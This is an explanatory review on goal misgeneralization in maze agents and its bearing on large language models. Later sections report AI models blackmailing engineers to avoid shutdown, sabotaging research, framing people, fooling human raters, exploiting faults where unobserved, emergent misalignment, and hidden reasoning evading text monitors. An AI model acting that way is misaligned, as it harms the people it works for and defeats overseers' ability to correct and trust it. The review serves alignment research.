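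Shape usually outweighed colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they would have without that stage.

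Early preferences could also block later ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. It probably had little need to learn about crosses because it already pursued red objects and so earned reward from the start of the second stage. The training curves support this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some runs it did not, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Reversing the order of two goals changed the final preferences only when the goals shared a feature.

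### A model of how preferences change

Brown and Young built a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It describes each agent with only ten numbers, w. A matrix S, which is the same for every agent, converts w into a value for each colour and shape. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape:

v = φ · S w,

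where φ is a list of zeros and ones that marks the object's two features. In a maze with only that object, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v).

The model simulates training by changing w to increase p + τ · h(p), where p is the probability that the agent reaches the goal. The second term rewards some randomness, since h(p) is largest when p is one half. The sum is largest when the goal's value, v, equals 1/τ. Brown and Young's fit gives τ = 0.698, so training raises v to about 1.43, and the agent then reaches the goal about 81 percent of the time.

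If training continues until this balance, it moves w to

w + [ (1/τ − φ · S w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ.

Geometrically, this is a projection that makes the smallest change to w that gives the goal a value of 1/τ. The fraction in brackets is the shortfall in the goal's value divided by a number that measures how readily training changes that value. If the goal's value is already 1/τ, w stays the same.

This example uses the fitted numbers for the red diamond and red cross and, for simplicity, starts every value at zero. The matrix SSᵀ shows how training on one feature affects another. Its entries are 4.516 for red with itself, 3.500 for diamond with itself and 0.352 for red with diamond.

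1. For the red diamond, ‖Sᵀφ‖² is 4.516 + 3.500 + 2 × 0.352 = 8.72. The shortfall is 1.43, and 1.43 / 8.72 is 0.164.
2. The value of red rises by 0.164 × (4.516 + 0.352) = 0.80, and the value of diamond by 0.164 × (3.500 + 0.352) = 0.63. The value of cross falls by 0.20, because its entries with red and diamond are negative.
3. The red cross now has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the second stage has a shortfall of only 0.83. For this object ‖Sᵀφ‖² is 12.57, and the same calculation raises the value of cross by 0.56 and that of red by 0.27.

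| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |

The model reproduces what the agents did. The preference for diamonds persists through the second stage, red becomes more valuable, and the earlier training blocks most of the preference for crosses. Two agents whose last goal was the same red cross end up ranking red and cross in opposite orders.

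The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of cases that were not near-ties. A version given only the last stage of training was right in 77.3 percent, and a version given both stages but not their order was right in 87.1 percent. Earlier training therefore matters a lot and the order of the stages only a little, at least in this model. When the researchers fitted the model only to one-stage agents, it also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives did.

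Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so an individual case, such as the red diamond agent's preference for red, may partly reflect its seed. They point out that averaging over many histories reduces this problem, but the 96 two-stage agents without distractors are copies of 12 first-stage agents, and a quirk in one of those could carry over to all eight of its copies. The experiment used only one network design, so it can't show whether a larger network would keep its early preferences longer.

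### Why colour wins in one experiment and shape in another

Earlier work on image classifiers partly supports Brown and Young's view that convolutional networks are biased towards shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network matched a picture of an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. It matched by shape 68 percent of the time on one set of pictures and 97 percent on another. The strength of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed, although they classified ordinary images about equally well.

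A network's design doesn't guarantee a shape bias. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested networks on images with reversed brightness, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images differed widely on the reversed ones, depending on their training data, design and initial parameters. There is also reason to expect networks to rely on colour in some tasks. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel, which is much simpler than identifying a shape.

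The size of the objects probably contributed to the difference between the maze experiments. In the original yellow-line game, a visible line or gem could be one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't be the whole explanation, since most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when both objects were easy to see. The colour channel explains much of that preference. Neither experiment supports a general rule that small agents follow colour or that they follow shape.

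### How a small difference at the start can grow

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight initial tendency into a strong one. A 2026 post by the research group Geodesic shows how in a toy model. The policy chooses among a few options, and each option i has a score η_i. Its probability is p_i = e^(η_i) / Σ e^(η_j), and training changes its score at the rate

p_i · (r_i − R),

where r_i is the option's reward and R is the policy's current average reward. The difference r_i − R is the option's advantage. The factor p_i appears because the policy learns about an option only when it tries it.

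Two options that earn the same reward have the same advantage, but the score of the more probable one rises faster, which makes it more probable still. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when two options share the highest reward, the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing in favour of the one that started ahead. The logarithm of the ratio p_A/p_B changes at the rate (p_A − p_B) · (r − R), where r is the shared reward and R is the average reward. This rate is positive as long as A is more probable than B and some other option lowers the average.

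Suppose, as a made-up example, that a policy starts by seeking the coin in 6 percent of episodes and the wall in 4 percent, and fails in the other 90 percent. The coin is at the wall, so both goals earn the same reward. By the time failures have fallen to 1 percent, the policy seeks the coin in 91.5 percent of episodes and the wall in 7.5 percent. The odds of seeking the coin rather than the wall have risen from 3:2 to about 12:1, although both goals earned the same reward throughout.

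Chance can also create the initial difference. If both goals start at 5 percent, the equations keep them equal. But real training estimates each update from a limited number of episodes, and one goal will come up more often by luck. That goal becomes more probable, so the policy tries it more often in the next batch. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same balanced starting point ended with very different mixtures. The mixtures varied more between runs when batches were smaller and updates were larger.

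Unequal rewards limit the effect. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that, in this model, every option that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. Training on levels that separate the coin from the wall should therefore lead the policy to go for the coin in the end, even if it starts with a tendency towards the wall. But a policy that rarely tries the better option may learn the worse one first and keep it for a long time, so the outcome of a short training run could still depend on the seed.

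Geodesic says that the toy model does not prove that the same thing happens in large language models. The model may not apply to maze agents either, because it assumes that the options already exist and that training only changes how often the policy chooses each one. A network with random parameters must first learn how to seek a coin, and the two goals share most of the skills it needs. The model may better describe a second stage of training, when the agent already has goals to choose from.

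### How many agents a comparison of sizes needs

If the seed can determine which goal an agent learns, a difference between one small network and one large network is almost no evidence about the effect of size. Averaging a few runs helps less than we might expect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm, differing only in their seed, into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

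*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents play a game where they score goals and defend their own. Five agents started from random parameters and earned reward only for goals. Two of them moved their peg into their own goal in about half of their episodes, and the other three did so in 18 to 29 percent. Among five agents that had first learned by imitation, none did so in more than 24 percent of episodes. The average was 34 percent for the first group and 13 percent for the second, but with five agents in each group, this difference did not reach 95 percent confidence.

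Network size can also change how much the seed matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule, which was to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. The test used new sentences for which the two rules gave different questions, so a network that followed the grammatical rule would score 100 percent and one that followed the simpler rule would score 0.

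The experiment used 80 networks for each setup. With three layers, the scores clustered around 70 percent, which suggests that these networks followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most networks scored 100 percent but some scored 0. The larger networks had learned to apply one rule consistently, and the random seed determined which rule. Someone who trained only one network of each size could have concluded either that a larger network fixes the problem or that it makes the problem much worse. These networks learned from examples instead of rewards, so the result may not carry over to game-playing agents, but their training was ambiguous in the same way as in CoinRun.

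The number of agents needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose we classify each trained agent as following either the proxy or the intended goal, and the true shares that follow the proxy are p₁ for small networks and p₂ for large ones. A standard approximation for the number of agents of each size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

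| Small networks that follow the proxy | Large networks that follow the proxy | Agents needed of each size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 percent | About 17 |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | About 90 |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | About 385 |

With five agents of each size, chance alone would often produce a convincing difference between the sizes. If half of all agents follow the proxy regardless of size, the two groups will still differ by at least 40 percentage points about a third of the time.

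Testing on more levels can't make up for training too few agents. Testing one agent on 1,000 levels measures that agent's goal precisely, but training could have produced other agents with different goals. Reusing the same seeds for both sizes doesn't help either, because a seed produces unrelated initial parameters in networks of different sizes, as Zhao and colleagues note. Researchers also need to vary every source of chance. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that initial parameters and the order of the training data had about equal influence on how models behaved outside their training data, though neither affected accuracy within it.

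Researchers who measure the share of levels on which each agent follows the proxy also need to know how much that share varies between seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating this variation with a small pilot of about ten seeds before choosing the final number of seeds. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn that standard tests can misstate the risk of error when the data violate the tests' assumptions. Results that cluster near 0 and 100 percent would violate them, so there is good reason to publish every agent's result and not only the average.

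Training 90 agents of each of two network sizes would take about 540 hours on one graphics processor, based on an estimate of 3 hours per agent for an easy Procgen game. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, the same comparison would take about 120 hours if larger networks trained equally fast. A comparison of this size is practical, but it would detect only fairly common differences. If agents like Agent-439 occur once in 500 runs, a group of 90 has an 84 percent chance of containing none.

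## What small agents can show about large AI systems

Training 90 maze agents at each of two network sizes could show how size affects the goals they learn. Whether the result would hold for a large language model depends on how much the two kinds of system have in common and on what we hope to learn from the small one.

Researchers call such stand-ins model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes language-model versions as controlled models that simulate behaviour that might arise in more broadly trained models. A model organism can prove that a failure is possible with a single clear case. It can also serve as a test bed for causes and remedies, but only if it shares the relevant causes with the larger system. Using it to forecast how often the failure will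 happen in larger systems requires knowing how the failure rate changes with size.

The small agents trained on CoinRun are enough to establish that a competent agent can learn an unintended goal even when its reward is correct. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Equally clear cases are harder to find in large models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites a conjecture by Shah and colleagues about InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The model competently answered questions that its developers didn't intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues suspect goal misgeneralization, but the reward came from human ratings, and faulty ratings could have had the same effect.

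### Why the failure could recur at scale

When two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward doesn't favor either one, however large the network is. A larger system can train on more situations, but people will also use it in more situations. Its developers are unlikely to think of every feature that might distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

Greater ability can make the outcome worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts which state will follow an action, and a reward model predicts the reward each state will bring. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, works this way. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and how much reward it would earn, and uses these predictions to refine its plan.

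If the transition model is inaccurate, the agent's plans fail and it acts incompetently. Improving the transition model should reduce that kind of failure. But if the reward model has a systematic error, better predictions help the agent reach the wrong outcome.

In a made-up example, a mouse's reward model assigns value to the corner of a maze and none to the cheese. The mouse reaches the corner only if it correctly predicts all 20 steps of the route. With 95 percent accuracy per step, it gets there in about 36 percent of mazes. With 99.5 percent accuracy, it gets there in about 90 percent. The mouse has the same goal in both cases, but goal misgeneralization is two and a half times as common when its predictions are more accurate.

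The argument assumes that improving the transition model leaves the reward model unchanged. In a single network the two might share many parameters, so training that improves predictions could also improve or damage whatever represents the goal. Ngo and colleagues offer the two-model agent as a source of intuition and say that how far networks without separate models plan in a similar way is an open question. The later work on Sokoban found such planning in one small network, but that network's objective was close to the intended one.

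Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat goal misgeneralization as one way people could lose control of powerful AI agents. They point out that an agent could behave as intended throughout training and safety testing and diverge only when people start using it. They also cite a 2024 study for the claim that current systems tend to become more prone to misalignment and deception when trained with more computation. Later results on size are more mixed.

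### What a large model has that a maze agent lacks

A maze agent starts with random parameters and learns everything from the game. A large language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, so when reinforcement learning begins, it already has information about coins and why someone might want one. Developers can also tell it the goal, and an instruction to collect the coin would resolve an ambiguity that remains after training on 100,000 CoinRun levels.

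Pretraining should make many intended goals easier to learn. Under the compression theory, a complex feature requires much less additional capacity if the network already represents it. Ngo and colleagues also note that a model that learns to follow requests benefits from understanding what people usually want.

But a network can represent the right goal without pursuing it, as the maze network sometimes represents the cheese without pursuing it. Knowledge of human intentions can even help a model exploit a faulty reward. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that behaves well most of the time and exploits faults only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Such a policy needs information about its own training and supervision. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of test questions on these subjects. A maze agent's training would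 not teach it about supervisors or tests, so maze agents are poor model organisms for this kind of failure.

Goal misgeneralization is also harder to distinguish from reward misspecification in large models. The CoinRun reward is correct by construction, but the human ratings used to train large models can be wrong. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy trained from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human supervisors rewarded it. When a large model misbehaves, researchers often have to establish first whether training rewarded the misbehaviour.

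Finally, large models go through many stages of training. Brown and Young's maze agents went through at most two, and even then their early preferences often persisted. Pretraining is an early stage for a language model, and it could leave behind unwanted tendencies as well as useful knowledge.

### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic's work on its Claude models provides evidence for both sides. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it.

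The researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, whether it had spread from other parts of training, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model acted on its own and used software tools. They suggest that where safety training didn't apply, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is one sign of this.

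This resembles the limited training coverage in Maze, where the mouse rarely had to choose between a distant corner and distant cheese. But the mouse learned its proxy from the rewarded task, while Claude's unwanted behaviour seems to have come from an earlier stage of training.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas. They generated thousands of scenarios in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which it behaved well. For comparison, they also trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. They measured how often the resulting models misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

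| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | None | 22 percent |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3 percent |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 percent |

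Training on similar dilemmas almost eliminated misbehaviour in these tests but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on the audits as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

This result is a reason to interpret the coin experiments cautiously. Training with randomly placed coins improved an agent's choices on levels with randomly placed coins. This is good evidence about those levels, but researchers would need a different kind of test, perhaps in another game, to find out whether the agent had learned anything broader. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on cases similar to the test cases can be risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the remaining problem harder to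 detect.

The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal. A model had rewritten each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. A maze agent can't be taught in an equivalent way, because it can learn that an action earned reward but can't read an explanation of why the designer wanted it. Experiments on small agents may therefore make it seem harder than it is to teach a large model the intended goal.

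Other training data helped without resembling the tests at all. In one experiment, a combination of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and Kutasov and colleagues report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that documents from an earlier stage can also change what a model learns later. Models first trained on texts about different "model specs", which describe how a model should behave, could end up with different values after the same alignment training. In the maze agents, early preferences similarly affected what the agents learned later.

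The effects of early training do not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in situations close to those documents. The effects tended to disappear once the model learned to reason through problems, and they didn't carry over to more realistic tests of conversations and agents, where models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as those trained on misaligned ones. The experiments used different models and documents from Anthropic's, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's results, but they suggest that an early stage can matter a lot in one training process and little in another.

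In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training still often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Large AI systems therefore still have the problem that the small agents illustrate, although their size, broad knowledge and ability to follow instructions give developers more ways to address it.

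### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A maze agent that always goes to the wrong corner fails consistently, but a large model might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow and tasks get harder.

They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

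Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one another. The main quantity, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error.

Suppose the right place to stop on a line is 0. An agent that always stops at 2 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias. An agent that stops at −2 half the time and at 2 the other half has the same error, but its average position is 0, so all of the error is variance. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the wall would count mainly as bias.

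The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks or questions about AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

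The effect of size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

To study size under more control, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, a range that includes the size of the Maze agent. The task was to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

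f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b).

Here x is a list of four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The training data came from 20,000 runs of a hand-written optimizer, each 4,096 steps long. A network received the current position as a string of digits and had to predict the next step. In the test, each network started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

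Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers suggest that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Of the language-model experiments, this one is the most relevant to the question of network size and learned goals, because it trained small networks of several sizes to move towards a target. But the training data contained no second target that would explain the same steps, so the networks had no proxy to learn. RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). The small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, which is different from a tendency to pursue something else. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of goal misgeneralization.

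The scatter measured here may include consistent mistakes. The networks chose each digit without randomness, so the variance apparently comes from the different starting points. A network that always stopped slightly short of the target would stop on different sides of it depending on where it started, so most of its error would count as variance even though it made the same mistake every time.

RobertM also objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model improves in every respect. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08, total error falls by three quarters but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent. RobertM thinks the study overstates its results on size. Among four Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as size increased in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

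A reply on behalf of the study's authors accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the authors, defended the focus on the ratio, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but apply no meaningful pressure on how the errors divide between bias and variance.

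The finding on longer reasoning is more consistent, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. In that case, the greater variance would be a property of the questions and would be little evidence about the models.

Even if most errors of large models are scattered, a wrong goal could still be the more serious problem. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging many answers from the same model reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. Repeating a CoinRun level ten times and taking the most common result would make an unreliable agent look better, but an agent that prefers the wall would still end up at the wall. In many real tasks, repetition isn't possible because actions can't be undone.

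Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between the training objective and what the designer intended. They worry that the second part will dominate as models become more capable, while variance and the first part shrink towards zero. Pan and colleagues' experiments with faulty rewards support the concern about the second part. But goal misgeneralization belongs to the first part, which need not shrink if training never separates the intended goal from the proxy. Hägele and colleagues' benchmarks have well-defined right answers and weren't built to offer a proxy, so they can't show how that part of the error changes with model size.

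### Model size and emergent misalignment

Studies of emergent misalignment compare language models of different sizes more directly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed harmful aims in unrelated conversations after training on insecure code. The training data itself contained bad behaviour, so this isn't goal misgeneralization in the usual sense. But the data was also ambiguous, because a model could fit it either by learning to write insecure code or by becoming harmful in general.

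Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two random seeds for each open model. They then asked both copies to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one that begins with a friend's betrayal. After training on secure code, one model's answer was to end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the friend with a gun. Another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the two copies' average scores.

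| Model | Parameters | Difference, seed 1 | Difference, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with up to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. It was 0.90 when the researchers used medical training data.

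These results show that a forecast from small models could go badly wrong. None of the nine open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters showed a significant effect with both seeds. Someone who tested only those nine might have concluded that training on insecure code doesn't reliably make a model misaligned, and would have been wrong about the largest models. An experimenter who used only one seed per model could have missed the effect in three of the five models in the table.

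Size isn't the only explanation, however. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, but only the version with further training after pretraining showed the effect with both seeds. Models that were better aligned at the start also changed more, even after the researchers controlled for size. The apparent threshold of 200 billion parameters depends on the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used models of only 7 and 8 billion parameters whose pronounced emergent misalignment came from training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice.

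Earlier studies also disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which medical training data made about 42 percent of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, compared with 0 to 9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. They also cite Dickson and colleagues, who compared models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models tended to be less misaligned. That result was not statistically significant, and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect.

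The length of training also mattered. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. In Cheese on a Dish, by contrast, longer training moved the smaller agents away from the proxy. A plausible explanation is that a few levels in the grid world penalised the proxy, while nothing in the insecure-code training penalised harmful behaviour elsewhere.

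Even other language models are an unreliable guide for predicting how a large language model will behave, and the game agents are a worse one. The agents' failure rates depend on choices such as how often the coin moves in CoinRun, and experimenters often made those choices to produce the failure. No one has measured how failure rates in CoinRun relate to failure rates in any language model.

### Testing remedies and tools on small systems

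There is a stronger case for using small systems as test beds, because a remedy or inspection method developed on them can be useful in larger ones even if the failure rate differs. One encouraging example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures of language models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used.

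That 4.7-fold increase is small compared with the gap between the Maze agent and a large language model such as Gopher, which is more than seven such increases in a row. The remedies were also transferred between language models, while a method from a grid world would have to work with a different kind of training as well. Regret-based training, for example, worked best when the best possible return was known exactly, and nobody knows how to calculate that for an open-ended conversation.

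Small agents allow experiments that would be impractical with large models, such as training hundreds of copies with different seeds or tracing a planning mechanism through a network's weights. Their results are most useful as hypotheses about causes, which researchers can test in larger systems. The finding that extra training levels help only if they separate the goal from the proxy is a good candidate for such tests, because it follows from what training rewards and doesn't depend on the details of a game.

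Tools for looking inside networks are also becoming more important. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly to understand fully how networks work, now focuses more on research that could help with safety within 18 months, including ways to monitor a model's internal activations.

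A tool that works on a model organism may work partly because the organism is artificial. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each given extra training on a narrow subject. For example, some had learned false facts about baking cakes, and one had learned from purely numerical data to prefer cats.

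The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words. They translated this average into words. For the model that preferred cats, the results included "cat" and "kitty". When they added the average difference to that model's activations, the model wrote about cats in answers to unrelated questions. An AI agent given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the extra training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

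The traces probably come from overfitting to data on a single topic. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the extra training removed most of them. A method that finds a planted goal in a model trained on a single topic could therefore fail to find a goal that arose during broader training.

Game agents may have a similar weakness, although they were trained from scratch rather than from a general model. A network that has only seen mazes has little to represent besides walls, a mouse and cheese, which probably makes the cheese channels easier to find. A harder test would place the unwanted goal in a network that had also learned many other tasks. Such a network can be difficult to build, because mixing in other data sometimes kept language models from fully learning what the researchers were trying to teach them.
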